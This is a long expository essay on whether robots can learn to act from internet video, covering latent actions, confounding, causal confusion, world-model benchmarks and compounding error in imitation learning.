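Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, showed that a code can contain the appearance of the next frame as well as the movement. They used paired recordings of two different robots, A and B, making the same movement. The encoder received the current frame of robot A and the next frame of robot B, and the decoder had to apply the resulting code to A. If the code had described only the movement, the decoder's output would have shown A after moving. Instead it looked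 like B, because the decoder had learned to copy part of the next frame from the code.

### How much harder video is in the worst case

More video doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, studied movement that doesn't depend on the agent's actions, such as geese walking beside a path. In one of their examples, a screen shows many identical mazes, each with its own player, and the agent will control only one of the players. The learner can't tell from video which one, so it has to keep track of them all. With 100 mazes and ten possible positions in each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. If the recordings included the agent's actions, the learner could see which player moved left whenever the action was "left", and ignore the other 99.

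Their theorem concerns a learner that uses video to sort every frame into one of L states, then learns to act using only those states. For any shortfall ε, there are environments where the learner ends up more than ε below the best possible reward if

L ≤ 2^(1/(4ε) − 1)

This limit is about 17 million states for a shortfall of 0.01 and over 500 trillion for 0.005. The result holds however much video the learner has and however long it practises afterwards. The learner could learn the same environments efficiently if the recordings included actions.

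This is a worst case. Misra and colleagues also proved that, without such independent movement, a model can learn the right states by predicting future frames if the videos cover enough situations. They say the lower bound also applies to latent actions, but they expect latent actions to work in cases such as 3D games, where the player's action usually explains most of the change on screen. The theorem also assumes that the learner has only the frames, but internet videos come with titles and speech, which often show whom to watch.

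Misra and colleagues added drifting coloured diamonds to simple games. Agents whose models had learned by predicting future frames did worse as the diamonds got larger, while a method that learned from recorded actions still did well.

### Telling the model what to look at

Later methods supply some of the missing information without recording the actions. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) used existing software to outline the agent in each frame and scored the decoder only on the pixels inside the outline. The encoder still received the whole frame, but encoding the background no longer reduced the error. The table gives scores as a percentage of the expert's performance, for simulated bodies like those of Nikulin and colleagues and for a simulated robot arm. The last row uses exact outlines from the simulator.

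| Method | Bodies, plain scene | Bodies, distractions | Arm, plain scene | Arm, distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard latent actions | 24% | 8% | 85% | 64% |
| Codes learned with some real actions | 61% | 57% | 73% | 78% |
| Only the agent's pixels scored | 51% | 38% | 83% | 84% |

When the outlines came from the software, the bodies scored almost as well with distractions, at 36%. So a model can recover much of the performance lost to distractions without any actions until the last step, although real actions still worked better for the bodies. Someone has to mark the agent in the first frame, which is easy in these simulations but harder in a video that cuts between three cooks. In video from a head-mounted camera, the hands also shift across the picture when the wearer's head turns, so an outline alone doesn't separate hand movement from head movement.

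*Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (2026) uses a text prompt about the task instead of outlines. A model trained on pictures and text receives the prompt, and the decoder predicts that model's features rather than pixels. This also improved success rates with the simulated arm. Lee and colleagues explain that these different repairs work because each pushes the encoder towards giving the same movement the same code when the surroundings change.

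Movement by other people is sometimes worth keeping. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports that its model learned codes for events such as a person entering a room, and could transfer those events from one video to another. A household robot's world model should predict such an event, but its policy shouldn't treat it as an action the robot can take. Because the videos didn't all show the same kind of body, the codes mostly described changes at particular places in the picture. Using them to control a robot would still require mapping them to its joints.

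### Forces that leave a trace and forces that don't

McCarthy and colleagues list force and the sense of where one's limbs are among the things video lacks. But some forces have visible effects, as when a sponge flattens under a thumb or a heavy bag pulls its handles tight. When Bruce and colleagues trained a version of Genie on robot videos without action labels, it learned how a bag of crisps changes shape as a gripper handles it.

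Movement is also evidence of force. By Newton's second law, the total force on an object is its mass times its acceleration, so a model that could estimate a ball's mass could work out roughly how hard somebody threw it. But this gives only the total, and forces that cancel out don't affect it. Suppose the woman holds her jar still between finger and thumb, each pressing with force N. The jar stays up if

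2μN ≥ W

where W is its weight and μ measures the friction between skin and glass. If the jar weighs 5 newtons (about half a kilogram) and μ is 0.5, each side must press with at least 5 newtons. She could be using 6 or 30, and the film would look almost the same. A robot that copied the position of her fingers might drop the jar or crack it.

Until a stuck lid moves, a gentle twist and a hard one look much alike on video, apart from weak signs such as whitening knuckles. Texture is partly visible, since a camera can show that a glass is wet or a cloth is rough. But a thin film of oil on a jar may not show up at all, while someone holding the jar would feel it slipping and tighten their grip.

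Missing information about forces may explain LAPA's failures, but there are other possible causes. When putting objects in a sink, its robot reached the object more often than OpenVLA's (83% of the time against 67%) but failed the task more often, mostly because it closed the gripper too early. Ye and colleagues think that 150 demonstrations with one or two grasps each were too few to learn from. The codes may also have been too coarse for fine movements.

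Robot recordings often leave out forces too. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from such recordings, yet it could pick up a cup and move it. A gripper can usually hold a sturdy cup by closing until it stops, but a ripe peach or a tight lid leaves much less room for error. A robot with touch sensors could learn from video where to hold the peach, then learn through its own practice how hard to squeeze. This would be compatible with the moderate claim if the practice were short.

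### One movement, several goals

When the woman reaches for the jar, she might want to open it, read the label or move it out of the way. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal g after seeing a movement m:

p(g | m) ∝ p(m | g) × p(g)

If someone is equally likely to reach for a cup whatever their goal, seeing the reach doesn't help us infer the goal. Suppose that people who reach for a cup want to drink from it 60% of the time, wash it 30% of the time and pass it to somebody 10% of the time. Those are still the best estimates after we see the reach. If the hand then turns towards the sink, as it does for 90% of washers but only 5% of the others, the probability of washing rises to 89%.

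Later frames therefore help recover goals as well as actions. A training program can treat the result at the end of a clip as the goal and teach the policy to reach it. But the result may not be what the person intended. If the woman drops the jar, the program treats breaking it as her goal. The policy can still learn how to break a jar from the clip, but not what people usually do with jars. The intended result may also come long after the clip ends, as when somebody freezes a sauce for next month.

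Baker and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model trained on videos of people with different goals can fail to show abilities it already has. Their policy had learned from 70,000 hours of web video, including videos of the start of a game. Training it again on just those early-game videos taught it no new skills, but the retrained policy made 2.5 times as many crafting tables, presumably because nearly all the players in those videos were trying to get started. The retrained policy was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning started from the original policy, the agent learned to build furnaces but never to smelt iron in them.

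People narrating a video sometimes state their goals. A cook who says "now I'll loosen the lid" has labelled the next few seconds of video. But people also talk about what they did a minute ago or what their children are up to, and they rarely mention movements they make without thinking. When Baker and colleagues gave their policy the captions from Minecraft videos, it became only "weakly steerable". Researchers later got it to follow short written instructions using only about 2,000 clips labelled with instructions.

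Even accurate labels don't ensure that a model uses them. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot policy that succeeded at 47.8% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks when trained with written instructions. A version trained without them succeeded at 44.6%. The scenes in training and testing were so similar that the picture alone usually gave the task away. If a scene v almost always comes with the same instruction g, then

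p(a | v, g) ≈ p(a | v)

and the model can predict the action a without reading the instruction. Internet video probably has the same weakness, since a film that starts with flour, eggs and a bowl nearly always goes on to show somebody baking. A robot that had learned from such films might start on a cake when somebody asked it to put the eggs away. To learn the difference, it would need examples of people doing different things with the same ingredients in front of them.

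## Whether watching can teach the effects of one's own actions

A model that correctly inferred every action in a video could still be wrong about what would happen if it took those actions itself. People act for reasons, and when the video doesn't show those reasons, a precaution can look like the cause of an accident.

### Seeing, intervening and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels. At the level of seeing, we ask how often y happens when x has happened, written P(y | x). At the level of intervening, we ask how often y would happen if somebody made x happen, written P(y | do(x)). At the level of counterfactuals, we take a particular case in which x and y both happened and ask whether y would still have happened if x had been different.

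Imagine a collection of kitchen videos in which half of the pans are hot. Viewers can't tell which ones, but the cooks usually know. They use a cloth on 90% of hot pans and 10% of cold ones. Hot pans burn 10% of the people who pick them up with a cloth and 80% of those who use bare hands, while cold pans burn nobody. In 1,000 clips, we would expect these results:

| Pan and method | Clips | Burns |
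|---|---|---|
| Hot, cloth | 450 | 45 |
| Hot, bare hands | 50 | 40 |
| Cold, cloth | 50 | 0 |
| Cold, bare hands | 450 | 0 |

In the footage, people get burned in 45 of 500 cases (9%) when they use a cloth and in 40 of 500 (8%) when they use their bare hands. The cloth seems to make burns slightly more likely because people mostly use it on hot pans. Heat is a confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both what a person does and what happens afterwards.

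Now suppose somebody makes everyone use a cloth, whatever the pan. The share of hot pans among cloth users falls from 90% to the 50% found among pans in general. If h stands for whether the pan is hot or cold, the two calculations are:

P(burn | cloth) = Σ P(burn | cloth, h) × P(h | cloth) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 9%

P(burn | do(cloth)) = Σ P(burn | cloth, h) × P(h) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 5%

The same calculation for bare hands gives 40%, so the cloth prevents seven out of eight burns. A viewer who can't tell hot pans from cold ones can't work this out from the clips, and more clips of the same kind wouldn't help, as with the cup and the unseen hands.

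A robot that chose the method with fewer burns in the footage would always use its bare gripper and would damage it on 40% of pans. A robot that copied people without sensing heat would use a cloth on a random half of the pans and would be damaged by 22.5% of all pans, while the people it copied were burned by 8.5%.

Counterfactual questions are even harder to answer. Suppose a man has burned himself on a pan with his bare hands, and we ask whether he would have burned himself with a cloth. The pan must have been hot, but even the full set of figures doesn't determine whether the 10% who burn themselves through a cloth would all have burned themselves without one. The chance that he would still have burned himself with a cloth could be anything from 0 to 12.5%. An agent can decide what to do next without knowing this, because it needs to know only the effects of interventions.

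The gap between seeing and intervening is general. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem that even complete knowledge of statistical associations is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. This weakens the strong claim wherever the right action depends on something that video doesn't show. It weakens the moderate claim less, because a little acting may be enough to fill the gap. For example, if a robot picked up 20 pans with a cloth and 20 without, choosing by coin toss, we would expect about one burn with the cloth and eight without.

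### Copying an effect as if it were a cause

An imitator can also go wrong when the camera shows everything that matters. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can predict the driver's braking very well from the light. On the road it drives badly, because it waits for the light before braking, and the light stays off until the car brakes. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians instead.

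This mistake is known as causal confusion. To test how common it is, de Haan and colleagues took some simple control tasks and Atari games and added the demonstrator's previous action to what the policy could see, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. The policies then needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, the extra information made the policy better at predicting moves in recordings it hadn't seen, but worse at playing the game. In an earlier driving experiment by another group, a policy that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but had almost twice as many collisions.

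A low prediction error on recordings is therefore weak evidence that a policy can act, and people's videos contain many misleading cues. A policy trained on head-camera footage might learn to open a drawer when the picture swings towards it, and a robot with a fixed camera would then never open one. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations where the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and fail when somebody moves the bowl. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that they can make the problem worse.

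De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's own remedy uses interventions. They trained a policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, for instance with or without the dashboard light. To find the right subset, they either let different versions of the policy act and compared their scores, or asked an expert what to do in situations where the versions disagreed. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs, so checking them all is impractical when the inputs come from pictures. A robot policy in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), for example, turns each picture into 153,600 numbers.

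Some mistakes that policies learn from recordings can be corrected with recordings alone. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) corrects policies that have learned to repeat the previous action, and it does so without letting them act during training. The method works because the researchers know which cue is misleading. With internet video, nobody could list the misleading cues in advance.

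### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

In the kitchen clips, the pan is cold in 450 of the 500 cases where a cook picks it up with bare hands. A model trained on the clips will learn this pattern. Suppose the model then controls a robot, can't sense heat, and chooses at random to use bare hands. If it treats its own choice like a cook's, it will estimate a 90% chance that the pan is cold. The true chance is still 50%, because the choice didn't depend on the pan's temperature.

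The simplest case in *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, but not told where the prize is, picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. The paper calls this error self-delusion.

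The error can build up over time. In another of their examples, an expert plays a machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time. A model that copied the expert and treated its own pulls as evidence of which lever was best tended to repeat its earlier choices. In two of three 20-round games, it settled mainly on a wrong lever. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three games.

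The change to the mathematics is small. If h is the hidden fact, a the agent's action and o the result, the two ways of updating are:

- treating the action as evidence: P(h | a, o) ∝ P(h) × P(a | h) × P(o | a, h)
- treating it as an intervention: P(h | do(a), o) ∝ P(h) × P(o | a, h)

The second line drops the factor P(a | h), the probability that an informed expert would have chosen a. The agent then learns from the effects of its action but not from the fact that it chose that action.

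Training a model to do this is harder. Ortega and colleagues have the model choose an action, and then an expert reveals what they would have done in the same situation. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, while the game continues from the model's own. This requires an expert who is present and knows the hidden fact. A recording can't replace the expert, because once the model opens a different box from the one in the recording, the recording no longer shows what happens next. Switching to a recording in which somebody opened that box doesn't help, since the prize may have been somewhere else that day. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events would have this problem. Somebody has to add assumptions about what the hidden facts might be, and the researchers left open how to do so.

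Ortega and colleagues' argument applies to language models too, and their paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps insisting on cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it. Language models have nevertheless become capable agents, so self-delusion doesn't prevent that in practice. One reason may be that the situation often reveals the hidden fact, as when the pan is visibly smoking. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to do little harm in such cases. Another is that language models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they learn by acting. A model pretrained on video would probably need reinforcement learning too.

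### What filmed actions reveal

A person who picks up a hot pan on film is intervening in the world, and the burn is a real effect of what they did. Video therefore records more than things that merely happen together, such as umbrellas and wet streets, although these objections can make it sound otherwise. The footage differs from an experiment only in how people chose their actions.

Often this difference doesn't matter. A lid comes off when somebody unscrews it, whatever their reason. If nothing that influenced the choice also influences the result, then P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) are equal. If the camera shows the confounder, they are also equal among cases where the confounder is the same. A viewer who can see steam can compare hot pans with each other, and will find burns in 10% of cases with a cloth and 80% without. Speech can also reveal the confounder, as when a cook warns somebody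 that the handle is hot.

Footage also contains accidental experiments. Suppose people pick up every pan with a cloth in kitchens that have one within reach of the stove, and with bare hands in kitchens that don't. Burns will then follow in 5% of cases in the first kitchens and 40% in the second. An experimenter who told people which to use would get the same figures. A model could learn them by training to predict burns from what the footage shows of the kitchen.

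That calculation assumes the kitchens are otherwise alike, but people who keep a cloth by the stove may be more careful cooks, and people without one may wait for the pan to cool. Economists and doctors work hard to check such assumptions, but training a model only to predict frames does not particularly reward checking them. Accidental experiments also require somebody to have done the less sensible thing, because if every cook used a cloth on every hot pan, no clip would show what happens to a bare hand.

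The case for video is strongest for ordinary mechanical effects, where the same movement has much the same result whoever makes it. It is weaker for choices that depend on weight, heat, tightness or something the person filmed already knew. A robot needs to get both the effects and the choices right, but it may need to practise only those choices.

### Learning how to experiment by watching

A model might also learn from recordings how to find things out, and then do so once it can act. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether somebody could similarly learn to be a scientist by reading a textbook of past experiments.

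In their first test, each episode had five variables, A to E, with hidden links between them. An expert set each variable in turn and observed what changed. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. An agent learned from recordings of the expert by behavioural cloning. The researchers excluded from the recordings every system in which D influenced E, even indirectly, and then tested the agent on systems where D was the main influence on E.

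The agent copied the expert's method rather than its conclusions. It ran its own experiments, discovered the link it had never seen in training, and scored close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations. In a further test with ten variables, the agent was told which five were relevant and correctly experimented on only those, including in combinations that were new to it. But it had to be able to act during testing, because watching the new system was not enough.

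Lampinen and colleagues then tried a game in which the agent saw coloured shapes and had to pick the odd one out. Only one property counted in each episode, either colour, shape or texture, and the agent could find out which by changing objects with a magic wand. The recordings included explanations in words, for example that shape was the property that counted. Agents that learned to predict these explanations did better than agents trained without them. When every rewarded object in the recordings was unusual in all three properties, the explanations determined which property an agent followed later.

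Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, succeeded at a written version of the game after four examples, including in episodes where the relevant property had never mattered in the examples. It needed explanations or written-out reasoning in the prompt to do this.

These results count against a stronger claim by Pearl, whom Lampinen and colleagues quote as arguing that any system trained on observed data is "back to level-1 of the hierarchy". They reply that a record of other people's interventions is still interventional data, just as the results in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads it.

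But their recordings contained a lot that internet video lacks. They listed the expert's actions as commands that the agent could also give. In the first test, they also included the value of every variable before and after each action. And the expert experimented on purpose, one variable at a time, in episode after episode. The closest thing on YouTube is perhaps a repair video in which a mechanic swaps one part at a time and explains what each swap rules out, but such videos are a small part of what people upload.

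The agent also began every test by experimenting, so Lampinen and colleagues' results support the moderate claim rather than the strong one. They tested small, artificial systems and acknowledge that learning by acting is often more effective.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent needs to know about causes, and can't just rely on habits that happen to work, if it has to cope with enough kinds of change. Their theorem applies to an agent that makes a decision in an environment where somebody may have altered any of the variables. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions. If its expected score always stays within δ of the best possible score, then its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The model's errors are roughly proportional to δ when δ is small,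 and vanish when δ is zero.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a robot has to label pans as hot or cold without seeing the stove. A pan is hot 80% of the time if its burner is on and never if the burner is off. Somebody tells the robot that they have switched on a share q of the burners. The best policy is to label a pan hot when

0.8 × q > 0.5

which means when q is above 62.5%. An observer who saw the robot switch from "cold" to "hot" at exactly that point could work out the 80%, even without access to anything inside the robot. With enough such tests, the observer could recover how all the relevant variables affect each other.

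Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To assess their risks correctly from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms, not just which symptoms went with which diseases on the old ward.

By the theorem, a robust agent must have a causal model, but the theorem doesn't require the agent to have learned it by acting. If the training data fit several causal models equally well, though, no amount of training on them can produce an agent that is robust in this sense. In the pan example, the clips fit both a world where cloths protect people and one where they do nothing, so an agent trained on the clips alone can't be relied on when the circumstances change. The strong claim holds only if the variety of internet video, together with the video model's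 own assumptions, rules out nearly all of the wrong causal models.

The result applies only to agents that cope with changes to every variable, which no person or robot does. An agent that copes with fewer changes may need to know less. The result also covers only decisions, such as a diagnosis, that don't alter the part of the world that determines the score, so it doesn't cover opening a jar. The later theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that act over many steps, and they suggest that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge.

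### The kittens in the carousel

Psychologists have argued over a similar question since 1963, when Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on kittens. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews the experiment and the long dispute that followed. Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten in each pair walked about while a mechanism carried the other along with it, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the researchers put the kittens on a platform with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so.

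Egocentric video is much like the passenger's view, since it shows a moving scene but gives the viewer no control over the movement. Held's group found similar effects in people. Volunteers who wore prisms that shifted their view sideways learned to correct for the shift if they walked, but not if somebody pushed them in a wheelchair. They also failed to correct for it when they moved the wheelchair themselves, which suggests that people have to practice the movement in question. In another study, kittens used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. They later passed the test with the first eye but failed it with the second.

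Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Some found that people adapted just as well when somebody else moved them, or without any movement. One group suspected that the passenger kittens had stopped paying attention, so it gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. These kittens learned to judge depth although they had never walked in the light. Bermejo and colleagues report that psychologists came to think self-produced movement was helpful but not essential, although it is again a requirement in some recent theories of perception. They add that "active" and "passive" are matters of degree, and the kittens that drove the go-cart had some control over what they saw.

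The toy cars are more relevant to video, since those kittens controlled nothing. Their success suggests that a learner can learn a good deal from watching if it attends to the right things, which is close to Levine's view that a goal directs perception. In another of Held's follow-ups, kittens that had spent time as passengers before they had a chance to walk needed more hours of practice to acquire a simple reaching response than kittens that had walked from the start. That result is less encouraging for pretraining on video first, but kittens differ from neural networks in so many ways that it is only a reason to test whether the order of training matters.

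### Predicting unseen physics

Researchers can test directly what a video model has learned from watching. In the Physics-IQ test, from *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), a model has to continue films of real experiments, such as a ball knocking over a row of dominoes. The 66 experiments cover solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism, and each is filmed from three angles. The model receives a written description and either the first three seconds of the film or only the last frame of that opening, then generates the next five seconds. Software compares where, when and how strongly things move in the generated and real films. Because an experiment never turns out exactly the same twice, the researchers filmed each one again. A score of 100% means that the model's film is as close to the first take as the second take is.

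Having models continue a film tests their grasp of physics better than asking whether a film looks plausible, but the test is easy to get wrong. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 films in one such test and found unclear or mistaken descriptions for 69 of them and movements unrelated to the experiment in 59. One description described a paintbrush as turning on a rotating platform when the platform was still. After the researchers corrected these faults, wrote the descriptions in the style each model's developer recommends, and gave every experiment equal weight, the ranking of six video models changed considerably. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.46, where 1 means no change, so about a quarter of all pairs of models swapped places. Claims that one video model understands physics better than another can therefore depend on the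 details of the test.

A model could also do well on Physics-IQ without knowing what its own actions would do, because it is given a description of what starts the experiment and only has to continue the video. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that a proper test of interventions ultimately needs recorded actions and their real outcomes.

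### Predicting the results of supplied actions

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *WorldOracle*. They recorded robots and people picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers, along with the exact movements. They then gave a world model the first frame and the movements, and had it generate the rest of the video. About 40% of the attempts in the main recordings failed, so a model couldn't do well by always showing success. A vision-language model checked whether statements about the real result, such as that the gripper is holding the green cup, were also true of the generated one. The table shows the average percentage of statements that were true of the generated videos. The robot is an AgiBot G2, and the full recordings last about two minutes.

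| World model | Robot, first 30 seconds | Robot, full recording | Human hands, first 30 seconds | Human hands, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | – | – |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | – | – |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | – | – |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 47.5 | 30.2 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | – | – |
| JointControlVideo | – | – | 55.5 | 56.3 |
| OSCAR | – | – | 53.2 | 48.9 |

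These scores are modest, since about 60% of attempts succeeded and a model that ignored the movements and always showed success might score around 60. The robot models had also trained on 1,779 recordings of the same robot doing the same four tasks, failures included. The human-hand models had no such training, so the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. DreamDojo, which learned latent actions from human video before it learned robot commands, did no better than IRASim, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to the video.

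The best model, GE-Sim 2.0, was much better at showing where the arm went than what it achieved. Over the full recordings, it scored 97 for the position of the arm across three cameras and 73.5 for keeping the arm and objects in the right places. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit and the generated one picks it up. *MiraBench* (2026) describes the same error in the video model Wan 2.2, which showed a robot cleanly lifting a milk carton that the real robot had failed to lift. *MiraBench* attributes the error to training data in which most attempts succeed.

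Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how strong this tendency is in *World Models Dream of Success*. They took successful robot demonstrations in simulation and changed the actions from a certain moment on, so that the robot gripped too weakly, for example, or let go too early. They then ran the altered actions to see what happened. A released world model, Cosmos Policy, predicted success for 79% of the sequences that failed. Given a success and a failure to compare, it rated the success higher only half the time, no better than guessing.

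Xu and colleagues also give a simple proof of how this can come about. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in a given situation x, so that the action is a fixed function π(x). For any model f(x, a) that predicts results from the situation and the action, there is another,

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

that ignores the action and fits the training data exactly as well. Training on such data gives a model no reason to learn what a different action would do. A real model may learn it anyway, by comparing similar situations, but nothing in the data requires it to.

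When the researchers trained the model further on their altered sequences, both failures and successes, it predicted success for only 30% of failing sequences and rated successes above failures 74% of the time. In three more training runs, it predicted success for up to 43% of failing sequences. On a real robot arm picking up a cup, a similar method reduced the failures that looked like successes from 27 in 30 to 10 in 30.

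In the most useful comparison for the question of video, Xu and colleagues trained two models on 140 failures each. The first model's failures came from a robot policy acting on its own, and the second's were made by altering successful demonstrations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first model rated successes 0.014 higher than failures, and the second rated them 0.124 higher. The altered sequences probably helped more because they show different actions from the same starting point, as a controlled experiment would, though the two sets of failures also differed in other ways.

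The better predictions have not yet raised the robot's success rate in simulation, which stayed at about 97%. The repaired model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, up from 31% before the repair.

All of these world models had been given the actions, as V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 were, and most still had trouble predicting what an unusual action would do. So even perfect action labels for internet video would not be enough to teach a model the effects of actions. The model would also need to see people do different things in much the same situation, which internet video rarely shows. A home cook, for example, usually uploads one successful attempt at an omelette and leaves out the ones that went wrong.

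## What edited video leaves out: failures, retries and recoveries

A cook who uploads only the successful omelette also leaves out what people do when an omelette starts to go wrong. A system that learns by imitation needs to see this because it will make mistakes too. Suppose a robot trained on a thousand such videos cracks an egg too hard and a piece of shell falls into the bowl. None of the videos show shell in a bowl, because the cooks either cracked their eggs cleanly or cut the part where they fished the shell out. The robot is now in an unfamiliar situation, so its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

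### How small errors build up

Researchers call this problem compounding error. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) uses it to explain why a robot trained only on demonstrations can easily succeed half the time but very rarely succeeds every time.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical limit on how bad it can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. In situations like those in the demonstrations, the policy π chooses a different action from the demonstrator π* with probability ε. Then

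J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The square is there because the policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 50 steps, mistakes could spoil as many as 25 steps on average, compared with 0.5 if each mistake spoiled only its own step. This is a worst case, but on some tasks the number of spoiled steps does grow with the square of the task's length.

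Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

If ε now stands for the error rate in situations the policy itself gets into, the limit becomes roughly

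J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For the eggshell, u is small, because an expert can fish it out in a few steps. For an egg on the floor it may be as large as T, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original one. The method worked well in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., but it needs an expert who can respond to the learner's mistakes. A cook on YouTube can't tell the robot what to do about the shell in its own bowl.

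### When the errors don't compound

Ordinary behavioural cloning sometimes does better than the classical limit suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied the usual version, which maximises the probability of the recorded actions. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

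Here R is the range of possible total scores, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The formula doesn't include the length of the task. For example, if success scores 1 and failure 0, and there are a million possible policies, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough to bring the shortfall down to 0.1 with 95% confidence, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. If every step adds to the score, R and the shortfall grow with the length, but not with its square.

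The proof is about whole demonstrations rather than single steps. It puts an upper bound on the chance that the policy will depart from the expert at any point in the task, and without a departure the policy won't reach an unfamiliar situation. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer tasks.

The result has conditions that internet video is unlikely to meet:

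- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If experts vary and every step counts towards the score, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.
- The learner uses one policy throughout, rather than learning a separate rule for each step. Most modern systems do this.
- The expert's policy is among those the learner could choose. This fails if the expert acted on something the learner can't sense, such as the heat of a pan.

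The learner must also be able to match the expert's actions exactly. That is possible with words or key presses, but no robot will turn its wrist by exactly the same angle as the demonstrator. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions like this one, a simple policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the physical system is stable, meaning that the effects of a small disturbance die away. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential error growth.

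Some methods reduce the problem in stable systems. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, policies that planned several actions at a time made much smaller errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines this method and a second one, collecting more exploratory demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations are "spread" enough to cover the situations around the expert's usual path. This is a point in favour of internet video, since thousands of people opening jars will hold them at many different angles. The footage may therefore include a robot's slightly wrong grip, although nobody in the footage reached that grip by mistake.

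### How much recovery is worth

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and any error ruins the task. The chance that it completes 500 steps is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If it can recover from a share r of its errors, the chance becomes

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))⁵⁰⁰

| Errors the robot recovers from | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Half | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 61% |
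| 99 in 100 | 95% |

Learning to recover from nine in ten errors helps as much here as making a tenth as many errors. The calculation assumes that recovery takes no extra steps and that an error doesn't make later ones more likely. It also assumes a 1% error rate for tasks of any length, but under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the chance of a first error at each step would have to fall as tasks get longer.

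### What reaches the internet

Footage of mistakes can be lost when people edit a video, when they decide whether to upload it, and when researchers choose which videos to train on. The researchers' choices are the easiest to check. *A Comprehensive Review of the Video-to-Text Problem* (2021) describes how researchers built HowTo100M, a large collection of instructional videos. They searched YouTube for everyday activities listed on wikiHow and kept videos that had English subtitles, had more than 100 views, ranked in the top 200 search results and ran for less than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes). A long, unedited recording of somebody struggling to put up a shelf would probably fail several of these rules, even though none of them is about mistakes.

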